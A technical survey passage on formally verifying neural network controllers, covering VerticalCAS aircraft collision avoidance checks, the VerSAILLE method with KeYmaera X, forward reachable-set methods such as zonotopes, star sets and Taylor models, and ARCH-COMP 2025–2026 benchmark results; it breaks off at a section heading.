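To find out how many counterexamples the straight segments had created, Julian and colleagues varied the length of the segments from 2 seconds down to an eighth of a second. They also repeated each test with segments that made the unsafeable region slightly too small instead of too large. Each setting apparently took 143,048 queries. With shorter segments, the number of counterexamples fell for the enlarged regions and rose for the reduced ones, as expected, but it stayed close to 16,600 throughout. The effect is small because, for an acceleration of g/4, a straight line across 2 seconds of the parabola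 is never more than about 4 ft from the curve. Nearly all the counterexamples must therefore have another cause. Some may be genuine mistakes by the network, and others may come from the endless overlap, the grouped climb rates or the conservative safeable test.

### Where two unsafeable regions meet

Many counterexamples lie on the boundary between two advisories, and better training could not remove all of them. A simplified case with only two advisories, a climb and a descent at 1,500 ft/min, shows why. The ownship is climbing at 20 ft/s, the intruder flies level, and the pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of g/4. The table uses the safe regions, in which the pilot follows one advisory indefinitely.

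| Time to loss of separation | Climb is safe if the intruder is | Descent is safe if the intruder is | Range of heights where both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | less than 98 ft above | more than 26 ft above | 73 ft |
| 7 s | less than 73 ft above | more than 51 ft above | 23 ft |
| 6.55 s | less than 62.2 ft above | more than 62.0 ft above | 2 inches |
| 6.4 s | less than 58 ft above | more than 66 ft above | None |

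The network must advise a climb for low intruders and a descent for high ones. With 8 seconds left, it may switch between the two advisories anywhere within 73 ft. This range shrinks as time runs out, and with about 6.547 seconds left it becomes a single point at a height of about 62 ft. After that, there is a gap in which neither advisory is safe, and the search ignores it.

To pass the check, the network has to switch at exactly that point. Because a network is an approximation, its boundary will run slightly above or below the point, leaving a thin strip of states in which the network advises a climb although only a descent works, or the reverse. Julian and colleagues found this pattern for the climb and descent advisories of VerticalCAS, where no other advisory was safeable near the meeting point. They concluded that no neural network could meet such a strict requirement in every situation.

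A weaker proposed requirement uses a region called *safeable2*, which contains the states in which at least two advisories are safeable. The check would ignore states with only one safeable advisory. Near the meeting point, the network could switch advisories anywhere within a small region.

This would remove many counterexamples, but it would also leave a gap in the proof. A safeable advisory guarantees that at least one safeable advisory will follow, not two, so an encounter could start in the safeable2 region and move into an unchecked state. The induction would need a new proof that a suitable advisory always leads back into safeable2. Julian and colleagues left the consequences of the idea to future work.

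A system that fails the check may still be safe. Julian (2020), in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, explains that a network's earlier actions may keep the system away from the states in which it would later act unsafely. In the example, an ownship that begins to climb or descend at 8 seconds may never come near the meeting point. The region check cannot account for this because it treats every state separately.

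### Checking only the states that matter

In most states of an encounter, almost any action is acceptable. Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* to reduce the number of states they had to check. Their work grew out of a project at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where an earlier project had built a fallback controller that takes over in critical states. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) report in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the two controllers in this design can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from its goal, so the team looked for a direct guarantee about the network.

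Genin and colleagues studied a simple game in place of a real avoidance system. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to intercept the ownship, which tries to escape with as little change of altitude as possible. The ownship can accelerate at up to 0.2 pixels per second squared, and the intruder at up to 0.15. The ownship's controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units, trained by trial and error.

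A state in this game is *critical* if the ownship can still be sure of avoiding the intruder, but only by choosing a suitable acceleration now. If the aircraft have more room, the ownship can accelerate in any way for one more step and still escape, so the network's choice does not need checking. In a critical state, the ownship has to accelerate either upwards strongly enough to pass above the intruder or downwards strongly enough to pass below it. Genin and colleagues computed limits for both accelerations and replaced them with constants in each cell of a grid. They then translated the network into formulas for the solver Z3, which tested whether the network's output stayed outside the forbidden range between the two limits.

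The state space, which consists of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict, was divided into 23.2 million cubes. Only 185,000 of them, or 0.8 percent, were critical and needed checking. Z3 proved the network safe in 21,400 of these, and over 90 percent of the other critical cubes contained a counterexample.

Genin's *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes the condition as conservative, so some of these failures may be spurious. The type of controller may also contribute. VerticalCAS can jump from one advisory to another, but this network's output changes continuously. Between a state where it accelerates hard upwards and one where it accelerates hard downwards, there must be states where its acceleration is intermediate. If those states are critical, the network fails there, however well it was trained.

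In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9 percent entered a critical cube. This suggests that the network usually avoids dangerous situations early on, which is consistent with Julian's argument. But the figure is an estimate from simulation and does not give the probability of a collision. An intruder that seeks out the network's weak spots could also cause critical states more often than they occurred in the sample.

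### VerSAILLE: turning a proof about the plant into a test for the network

For VerticalCAS, the link between decisions depended on an argument that nobody had formally proved for that system. In VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, a machine-checked proof provides this link. The method starts with a *control envelope*, which describes all the actions a controller may take in each state without specifying how to choose among them. A person proves in KeYmaera X that the plant stays safe for an unlimited time under any sequence of permitted actions. This proof covers infinitely many controllers at once, but it does not verify any particular one, as *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) notes.

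Adaptive cruise control shows how the next step works. Let p be the gap to the car in front and v the rate at which it changes, so v is negative when the cars are closing. The controller sets a, the rate of change of v, which can be at most B under full braking. The proof uses an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. Here it contains the states in which full braking can still prevent a crash:

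p > 0 and p ≥ v² / (2B)

Full braking is always permitted in this set. Any other a is permitted if the state will still be in the set after one control period T:

p + vT + aT² / 2 > (v + aT)² / (2B)

Suppose the gap is 25 metres, the cars are closing at 10 m/s, the following car can brake at 5 m/s² and the control period is one second. If the following car coasts for one period, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and full braking then takes 10 metres, so coasting is permitted. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 14 metres but full braking then takes 14.4 metres, so the envelope excludes this action. A further condition rules out a crash within the period.

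A tool called ModelPlex derives such a test from the proved model automatically. The network verifier then checks whether any state in the invariant set makes the network choose an action that fails the test. If none does, the network always chooses an action the envelope permits, and the proof already shows that such an action leads back into the invariant set. Teuber and colleagues proved by induction that the safety guarantee then holds for the network, with no time limit. They described the network as a program in the logic of KeYmaera X, so that the conclusion is a theorem about the plant with this network in control.

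The test contains squares and products of the network's inputs and outputs, which the fast network verifiers cannot handle. Julian and colleagues had enlarged their regions by hand to make them linear, which can produce spurious counterexamples. Mosaic, a method developed by Teuber and colleagues, also starts with linear bounds but then removes the spurious counterexamples. When a standard verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic takes the whole surrounding region in which no unit of the network switches between zero and non-zero output. Within this region, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant, so an exact solver can decide whether the original, nonlinear test fails anywhere in it. The solver's problem has one unknown for each network input, usually two or three in total, instead of one for every unit. The method is sound and complete for networks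 of this type.

Mosaic also divides the input space so that the verifier never analyses the same part of the network twice. For one of the aircraft networks, Mosaic produced 19,000 queries, whereas a simpler way of splitting the condition into cases could have produced 39 trillion.

For cruise control, the method found unsafe actions for about 3 percent of the inputs of a network with four layers of 64 units. Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, they proved it safe for trips of any length, except when the cars were almost touching, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof took about two minutes. Of four tools that compute reachable sets for a network in closed loop, only one proved anything about this system. It needed almost 12 minutes to show safety for 0.1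 seconds from 0.009 percent of the states. The comparison gives VerSAILLE an advantage, because a person had already supplied the invariant set and the proof about the plant.

In another test, a network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind and did not crash in 30,000 simulated steps. But verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when a simulation draws the wind at random.

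### The aircraft networks under a stricter test

For the VerticalCAS networks, Teuber and colleagues used the envelope from the simplest theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, which requires every new advisory to be safe indefinitely, not just safeable. They checked only states in which the previous advisory would still be safe if the pilot kept following it. In every counterexample, therefore, the system could have safely kept its previous advisory, but the network switched to one that was not safe.

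The analysis covered all level-flying intruders within 8,000 ft of the ownship's altitude and 6 to 40 seconds from loss of separation. The table compares the results with those from Reluplex.

| Previous advisory | Reluplex: counterexamples with "clear of conflict" | Reluplex: counterexamples with other advisories | VerSAILLE: verdict | VerSAILLE: counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 359 | 97 | Not reported | Not reported |
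| Do not climb | 438 | 117 | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | 249 | 200 | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 284 | 143 | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 223 | 138 | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | 281 | 129 | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | 238 | 216 | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | 324 | 127 | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | 209 | 185 | Unsafe | 7,846 |

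The two "safe" verdicts are consistent with the counterexamples from Reluplex because the two checks searched different states and applied different standards to the advisories. The verdict for "do not climb" depended on the exact step in Mosaic, since the linear bounds alone had left spurious counterexamples.

Both verdicts are limited in scope. Teuber and colleagues ignored every "clear of conflict" advisory, which accounted for two thirds of the counterexamples from Reluplex. When they let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Each verdict also covers only one network. If the network for "do not climb" advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, another network makes the next decision, and that network failed the check. The closed loop is therefore not proved safe, even for level intruders.

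Some of the failures lead to collisions in the model. In one, the system has already advised a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then orders a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 seconds later. Mosaic lists every region in which a network fails the test, so designers can use the results to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback controller has to take over.

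A positive result from VerSAILLE depends on the network verifier as well as the proof in KeYmaera X. The verifier runs outside the prover, so an error in it could invalidate the guarantee. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes establishing a trusted chain of evidence from the automated verifier to the proof assistant as a central challenge for verified neural controllers.

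## Forward reachable sets

Forward reachability starts from the initial set and follows the closed loop step by step. It examines only the states that the system can reach, plus those added by over-approximation, whereas the region checks on the VerticalCAS and cruise control networks covered many states that the closed loop may never enter. Those checks also required a person to derive the region first. For forward reachability, an engineer has to supply only the model, the network, and the initial and unsafe sets.

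### One step of the computation

The tool begins with a set X(0) that contains the initial set and has a convenient shape, such as a box. It then repeats the same operations for each control period k:

1. Bound the network's outputs, to get a set of actions that contains π(x) for every state x in X(k).
2. Push the states and actions through the plant equations, together with every permitted disturbance.
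3. Enclose the result in a new set X(k+1) of the chosen shape.
4. Stop without a proof if X(k+1) overlaps the unsafe set. Otherwise, continue from X(k+1).

If X(k) contains the true reachable set R(k), then X(k+1) contains R(k+1), because the states in X(k) lead to every state in R(k+1), and step 3 only adds more. By induction, every computed set contains the true one. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses this argument. The argument requires each enclosure to be sound, but not necessarily tight, so a developer can replace one sound method of bounding the network with another and the proof still holds.

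A collision avoidance system chooses from a short list of advisories, so the tool has to find which are possible. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) do this for the prototype ACAS Xu networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They store the reachable states as pairs, each with a box of plant states and the advisory in force. For each pair, they bound the network's five scores over the box and keep every advisory that might have the best score. Each of these advisories forms a new pair with the next box. The pairs record which advisory goes with which states, but their number can grow at every step.

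### A worked example

Consider a plant with a single state variable and a controller with a single rectified linear unit:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −0.5 · ReLU(x(k))

The system starts with x between 1 and 2, and x below 0 is unsafe. Each step halves x, so the system is safe. Whether a tool can prove this depends on how it stores the action u:

| | Separate ranges for x and u | u as a function of x |
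|---|---|---|
| Start | x in [1, 2] | x in [1, 2] |
| First action | u in [−1, −0.5] | u = −0.5x |
| After one step | x in [0, 1.5] | x in [0.5, 1] |
| Second action | u in [−0.75, 0] | u = −0.5x |
| After two steps | x in [−0.75, 1.5] | x in [0.25, 0.5] |

When the state and action are bounded separately, the lower limit after one step combines the state x = 1 with u = −1, which is the action for x = 2. The same mismatch occurs at the next step, where x = 0 is combined with the action for x = 1.5. The resulting range overlaps the unsafe set, so this calculation does not prove that the controller is safe.

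If the tool keeps u as a function of x, it can add x and u symbolically before it computes a range. The sum x − 0.5x simplifies to 0.5x, and the computed sets are exact. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) apply this idea to whole systems in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*. They describe the plant and the controller with linear expressions in shared symbols, which preserves the linear dependence between them.

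### Between two control instants

A controller acts once per period, but the plant moves continuously, so checking only at the control instants can miss a collision. In the encounters that Clavière and colleagues study, the ownship flies at 700 ft/s, the intruder flies at 600 ft/s, and the controller acts once per second. Head-on, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft/s. If they are 600 ft apart at one control instant and keep flying straight, they pass each other and are 700 ft apart at the next. Both distances are outside the 500 ft collision circle, but the intruder crosses the whole circle between the two instants.

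The tool therefore needs two enclosures for each period. One contains every state the plant passes through during the period, and the tool compares it with the unsafe set. The other is smaller, containing only the states at the end of the period, and the next period starts from it. *Validated simulation*, numerical integration that also bounds its error, provides both.

To find the enclosure for the whole period, the tool guesses a box B and tests whether

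X + [0, T] · f(B) lies inside B

Here X is the set of states at the start of the period, T is the period's length, and f(B) contains every rate of change the plant can have in B under the current action. If the test succeeds, the plant cannot leave B during the period. If it fails, the tool tries a larger box or a shorter period.

Suppose that, under the present action, the plant follows x′ = −x for half a second, starting between 1 and 2. The tool tries B = [0, 2]. The rates in B lie between −2 and 0, so x changes by between −1 and 0 in half a second, and the sum is [0, 2]. The test succeeds. For the end of the period, Taylor's theorem gives

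x(T) = (1 − T) · x(0) + (T² / 2) · x(s)

for some moment s during the period. Since x(s) is in B, x(0.5) lies between 0.5 and 1.25. The true range is about 0.61 to 1.21.

One box for a whole period can contain many unreachable states, especially if the plant follows a curve. Clavière and colleagues reduce this excess by dividing the period into shorter steps and computing a box for each. They also stop following a box once it lies entirely in a set of final states, for example when the intruder has left the range of the ownship's sensors, so the proof covers each encounter until it ends.

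Some methods leave out the motion between instants. Xie and Alanwar replace the plant with one step of the Runge–Kutta method, a standard formula for numerical integration, so their proofs apply to this formula. Extending the proofs to the continuous plant would require a bound on the formula's error at each step and an enclosure of the motion within the step.

### Linear bounds through a ReLU network

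In the worked example, the only unit was always active, so the action was exactly −0.5x. A real controller has many units, and some can be active for some states in the set and inactive for others. *Linear bound propagation* encloses each such unit between two straight lines, so that linear functions of the state bound the controller's output above and below.

Let z be the input of a unit, and suppose the tool knows that z lies between a and b. If a is zero or more, the output is z, and if b is zero or less, the output is 0. If a is negative and b is positive, the unit is *undecided*, and the output satisfies

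αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a) / (b − a)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

The tool then works backwards from the output. Suppose the output is F = c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ, where r₁ to rₙ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound on F, the tool replaces each r that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each r that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs of those units, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The tool substitutes these sums and repeats the procedure until only the network's own inputs remain:

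F(x) ≥ w · x + v for every x in the box

To minimize the right-hand side, the tool sets each input to the lower end of its range if its weight is positive and to the upper end if the weight is negative. It finds an upper bound on F the same way, with the lines exchanged. To find a and b for a unit deep in the network, the tool treats that unit as the output and repeats the procedure. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and its bounds are much tighter than those from passing separate intervals forward.

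F can include the plant equations as well as the network, so the tool can bound the next state directly. Suppose the controller in the worked example acts only above 1, with u = −0.5 · ReLU(x − 1), and the start is [0, 2]. The unit's input, x − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so the unit is undecided. Its upper line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2, so the next state is at least x − x/4 = 0.75x, which is never negative. With α = 1, the lower line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, so the next state is at most 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. The computed range is therefore [0, 1.5], which is also the true range. Bounding the state and the control separately gives [−0.5, 2], which is too wide to prove safety. With α = 0, the upper limit would be 2 instead of 1.5.

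*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* compares several tools on 128 random initial sets over a horizon of 10. CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, produced the tightest sets because it bounded several time steps jointly. The tool immrax, which used intervals in this test, was slightly faster than the paper's own method, but up to 95 percent of its results had infinite volume because the numbers overflowed.

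### What each kind of set keeps

The shape used to represent the sets determines which relations between variables are kept from one step to the next. A box takes little compute but loses all of these relations, as in the example of the two cars. It also overestimates the set even if the plant only rotates it. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. After eight such turns, the real square is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area. Akinwande and colleagues list this *wrapping error* as a drawback of their own tool, which reports boxes.

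*Zonotopes* avoid it by writing the state in terms of shared factors:

x = c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each β between −1 and 1

The point c is the centre, and the vectors g are called *generators*. The tool computes the exact result of a linear map, such as a rotation, by applying the map to the centre and each generator. In the worked example, the start is x = 1.5 + 0.5β and the action is u = −0.75 − 0.25β. Because both contain the same β, their sum is 0.75 + 0.25β, which gives the exact range [0.5, 1].

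A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, whereas the output set of a ReLU network is often neither. For each undecided unit, the tool replaces the ReLU's graph with a band between two parallel lines and adds a generator to represent the position within the band. The tool merges generators from time to time to keep their number manageable, which adds further over-approximation.

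A *star set* also has a centre and generators, but its factors only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It stays exact under linear maps and when the tool cuts it with a plane. At an undecided unit, the tool can therefore split the star into a part where the unit is active and a part where it is inactive, and treat both exactly. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) show that this splitting produces, in the worst case, 2 to the power v sets for a network with v units, or about 10³⁰ for a controller with 100 units. Early closed-loop tools merged the parts into one convex set or box after each step, which often added a large excess.

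The tool can also avoid the split by enclosing the unit's graph in a triangle, which has half the area of the zonotope's band. A star set can describe this triangle with inequalities. But each undecided unit then adds inequalities, and the tool has to solve an optimization problem to find a variable's range, whereas for a zonotope it only adds up the generators.

Two variants of the zonotope can also represent these sets exactly. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computes exact reachable sets for linear plants with a neural controller, using constrained zonotopes, whose factors must satisfy linear equations. *Hybrid zonotopes* include factors that can only be −1 or 1, so a single one can describe many separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the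 size of this representation grows in proportion to the number of undecided units. Using triangles for all of these units would make the sets too loose, so the paper's method uses them only where the effect on the result is expected to be small.

All of these sets have straight edges, and only the hybrid zonotope can be non-convex. A *polynomial zonotope* can also have curved edges because it allows powers and products of the factors. For example, the points (β, β²) form a piece of a parabola. Applying a polynomial map to a polynomial zonotope gives another one, so the tool can compute the result exactly. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each undecided unit by the quadratic b(z − a)² / (b − a)² and add an interval for the error. If z lies between −1 and 1, this interval is 0.25 wide, compared with 0.5 for the zonotope's band. The quadratic is less accurate when the range of z extends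 much further on one side of zero than on the other. The number of terms also grows with every layer, so the tool has to simplify the set repeatedly.

A *Taylor model* describes the state as a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. It suits curved motion because it preserves the nonlinear dependence on the initial state up to the polynomial's degree. The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables, because a polynomial of degree 5 in 12 variables can have 6,188 terms.

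Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial does not always make it more accurate. The polynomial approximates a function around one point, and Xie and Alanwar show that for some functions it cannot approximate the function over a wide set. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a common activation function in neural networks, has singularities in the complex plane at a distance of π from zero. If the range of z extends beyond π, the error of a Taylor expansion around zero grows with the degree. Chebyshev polynomials do not have this limit because they fit the function over the whole range. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the enclosure from a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 was about 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide.

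### Verisig: a sigmoid network as a hybrid system

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns a sigmoid network into differential equations so that existing reachability tools for such equations can be applied to it.

The method works because the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. Let z be the constant input of a unit, and let y start at 0.5 and follow

y′ = z · y · (1 − y)

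The solution is y(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−zt)), so at t = 1, y equals the sigmoid of z. A whole layer can be computed this way, with one such equation for each unit. The system then jumps to the next layer, where it computes the new inputs as weighted sums of the old outputs and resets every y to 0.5. The plant's state does not change during this artificial time.

The result is a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with jumps between *modes*. A network with L layers of N units becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, one input and one output for each unit. Ivanov and colleagues combined this system with the plant and passed the combination to Flow*, a tool that uses Taylor models. The rewriting is exact, so any excess comes from Flow*.

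Verisig proved that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill, and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. A method that approximates each sigmoid with straight pieces and solves an optimization problem was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. A greater difficulty for Verisig is its many variables, which Kochdumper and colleagues note make the reachability computation hard. Later tools mostly bound the network separately.

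The decidability results for sigmoid networks also differ from those for ReLU networks. Ivanov and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether the outputs of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer satisfy a given property, under mild conditions on the network's parameters. For deeper networks, their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory.

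### When a finite computation covers an unlimited time

Maler's rule of stopping once a step adds no new states also works with over-approximations. Let C be the union of X(0) to X(k). If X(k+1) lies inside C, then from any state in C the next state is also in C, so if C avoids the unsafe set, the system never enters it. This condition holds whenever X(k+1) lies inside a single earlier set, which is easier to check than containment in the union.

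The controller, the plant equations and the permitted disturbances must stay the same over time, or the motion from a state in C might be different later. For a continuous plant, the enclosures of the motion between control instants must also avoid the unsafe set.

In the worked example, this condition is never met from the starting set [1, 2]. The sets [0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5] and so on approach zero, and each contains states that no earlier set contained. But from the larger starting set [0, 2], the first step gives [0, 1], which lies inside [0, 2]. That one step proves the system safe forever from [0, 2], and therefore also from [1, 2]. The modified controller with the undecided unit passes the same test, because [0, 1.5] lies inside [0, 2].

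*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) turns this kind of inclusion into a formal proof. Its zonotope is a set of state-action pairs. The proof shows that, from any pair in the zonotope, after one control period the plant reaches a state for which the zonotope again contains an action, so the same argument applies to every later period. The proof uses the logic of KeYmaera X, so its conclusion does not depend only on the numerical tool that computed the zonotope.

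### The tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, tests these methods on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds, and immrax combines intervals or polytopes with linear bounds from CROWN.

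For each benchmark, the table omits tools that reported no result. "Verified" means the tool proved the required property, and "falsified" means it found a violation. Some properties require the system to reach a goal, with or without also avoiding unsafe states.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s, 50 steps | Verified: all four |
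| Cart with a rotating weight, staying in a box | 4 | 3, sizes not stated | 20 s, 20 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Cart with a rotating weight, reaching a goal | 4 | 3 of 20 units | 5 s, 10 steps | Verified: all four, for two controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 units | 10 s, 50 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the advisory | 5 of 20 units, in each of 9 networks | 10 s, 10 steps | Depends on the initial descent rate |
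| Single pendulum | 2 | Not stated | 1 s, 20 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach. Falsified: immrax |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Not stated | 1 s, 20 steps | Verified: CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach. Undecided: CORA |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | Not stated | 0.4 s, 20 steps | Falsified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Airplane | 12 | Not stated | 2 s, 20 steps | Falsified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
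| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 units | 3 s, 30 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach. Unclear: immrax |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 s, 50 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach. Undecided: JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 s, 40 steps | Undecided: CORA, JuliaReach |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s, 30 steps | Verified: CORA, CROWN-Reach. Undecided: JuliaReach |
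| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 of 64 units | 6 s, 30 steps | Verified: all four |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not stated | 10 s, 500 steps | Verified for a smaller start: CORA. Undecided: CROWN-Reach |

These systems are small, with at most 12 state variables, networks of at most about a thousand units, and horizons of at most 40 seconds. The results list no timeouts, but some proofs were slow. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, whereas CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only from an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume.

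No tool solved either the docking or the cart-pole benchmark as posed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear safety condition, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew without control. For the cart-pole, they suspect the cause is that the controller acts 50 times per second, since each step can add excess to the computed set. CORA verified the cart-pole only with the initial range of every variable reduced to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the initial set's volume.

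The VerticalCAS benchmark uses smaller networks than the ones Julian and colleagues checked against safeable regions. Its encounter starts with the intruder about 130 ft below a descending ownship, 25 seconds before the aircraft overlap horizontally. The benchmark treats any vertical separation of 100 ft or less during the next ten seconds as a violation. A violation is not a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from overlapping horizontally.

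The pilot may choose among several accelerations, but each analysis used a fixed rule for choosing one. With the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the system for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and falsified it for 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. When CORA and CROWN-Reach used the acceleration that brings the ownship closest to the intruder, the system passed only at 19.5 ft/s. The original requirement covers every choice the pilot may make, so it also fails at 22.5 ft/s. It remains unproved at 19.5 ft/s because another sequence of accelerations could lead the networks to different advisories.

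The tools can disagree about the single pendulum without any of them being wrong, because they analyze different closed loops. In immrax, the network acts continuously, whereas the other tools update the action only once per control period, and one loop can satisfy a requirement that the other violates. For attitude control, the report's table marks immrax's result as falsified, but its text describes a successful verification.

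Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) reported on the same 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, with a fifth tool, NNV, that did not take part in 2026. The other four tools' verdicts hardly changed between the two years. The main progress was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its software for Taylor models. Its time fell from 40 to 14 minutes for the less robust double pendulum controller, and from 232 to 66 seconds for the cart that must stay in a box.

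## Aircraft separation proved by reachability, compared with the safeable-region check

The VerticalCAS benchmark in ARCH-COMP covers ten seconds of one narrow kind of encounter. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved a guarantee without a time limit for their own VerticalCAS networks, starting from a much larger initial set. They divided the state space into fixed boxes, or *cells*, and tracked which cells the aircraft can reach, rather than following a single set whose shape changes.

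### Spreading marks over a grid

Before any motion comes in, a verifier examines the network alone. For each cell c, it finds the set A(c) of all advisories that the network gives anywhere in the cell. VerticalCAS has nine networks, so each cell has nine such sets. The rest of the method combines these sets with the plant equations:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter may begin.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory in A(c), compute a region that contains every state the aircraft can be in one second later.
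3. On a fresh grid, mark every cell that one of these regions touches.
4. Stop without a proof if a marked cell contains a collision. Stop with a proof if the marks are the same as one second earlier. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The marked cells always contain the true reachable set, because the method's two simplifications can only add states. The method assumes that the network may give any advisory in A(c) at any point of the cell, and it marks a whole cell even if a region touches only a corner. A collision cell may therefore be marked even though the real system cannot reach it. The published algorithm returns "unsafe" whenever a collision cell is marked, but Julian and Kochenderfer point out that this result does not prove the real system unsafe.

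Once the marks stop changing, the guarantee has no time limit. In principle they could keep changing forever, but they stopped in all the collision avoidance experiments.

For VerticalCAS, one second of motion is simple. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration, in feet and seconds. If the intruder flies level,

h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

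Suppose that in one cell the intruder is 300 to 310 ft above and the ownship climbs at 0 to 2 ft/s. After an advisory to descend, the pilot accelerates downwards at 11.2 to 13.2 ft/s². One second later, h′ lies between 303.6 and 316.6 ft and v′ between −13.2 and −9.2 ft/s. But the smallest height and the fastest descent cannot occur together, since one requires gentle acceleration and the other hard acceleration. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude such combinations with a quantity that does not contain a:

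2h′ + v′ = 2h − v

In the example, this sum must lie between 598 and 620. The smallest height and the fastest descent give a sum of 594, so that corner is outside the region.

Much of the excess depends on the size of the cells. If the region computed from a cell overlaps that cell, the cell stays marked permanently, even if the real system soon leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, had this problem when they first tried the method on an underpowered car that must rock between two hills to reach the top. On a slope where the engine only just overcomes gravity, large cells made the car appear stuck. They split every cell that could reach itself and ended up with 341,523 cells.

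The car example also gives a rough measure of the remaining excess. The car's control input is −1, 0 or 1, and Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance of at most w to this input. They proved that the car always reaches the top for w up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the car, it reached the top for every w below 0.5. For w between these values, the controller probably works, but the method cannot prove it. Smaller cells might narrow the gap.

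The same experiment shows why the first stage needs a verifier. With 100 random samples in each cell, Julian and Kochenderfer missed one of the 344,127 combinations of cell and action. A single missed action can make the analysis miss a path to an unsafe state. The verifier ReluVal, which bounds a network's outputs symbolically, found all the combinations in 73 seconds, less than half the time the sampling took.

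### VerticalCAS: separation for all time

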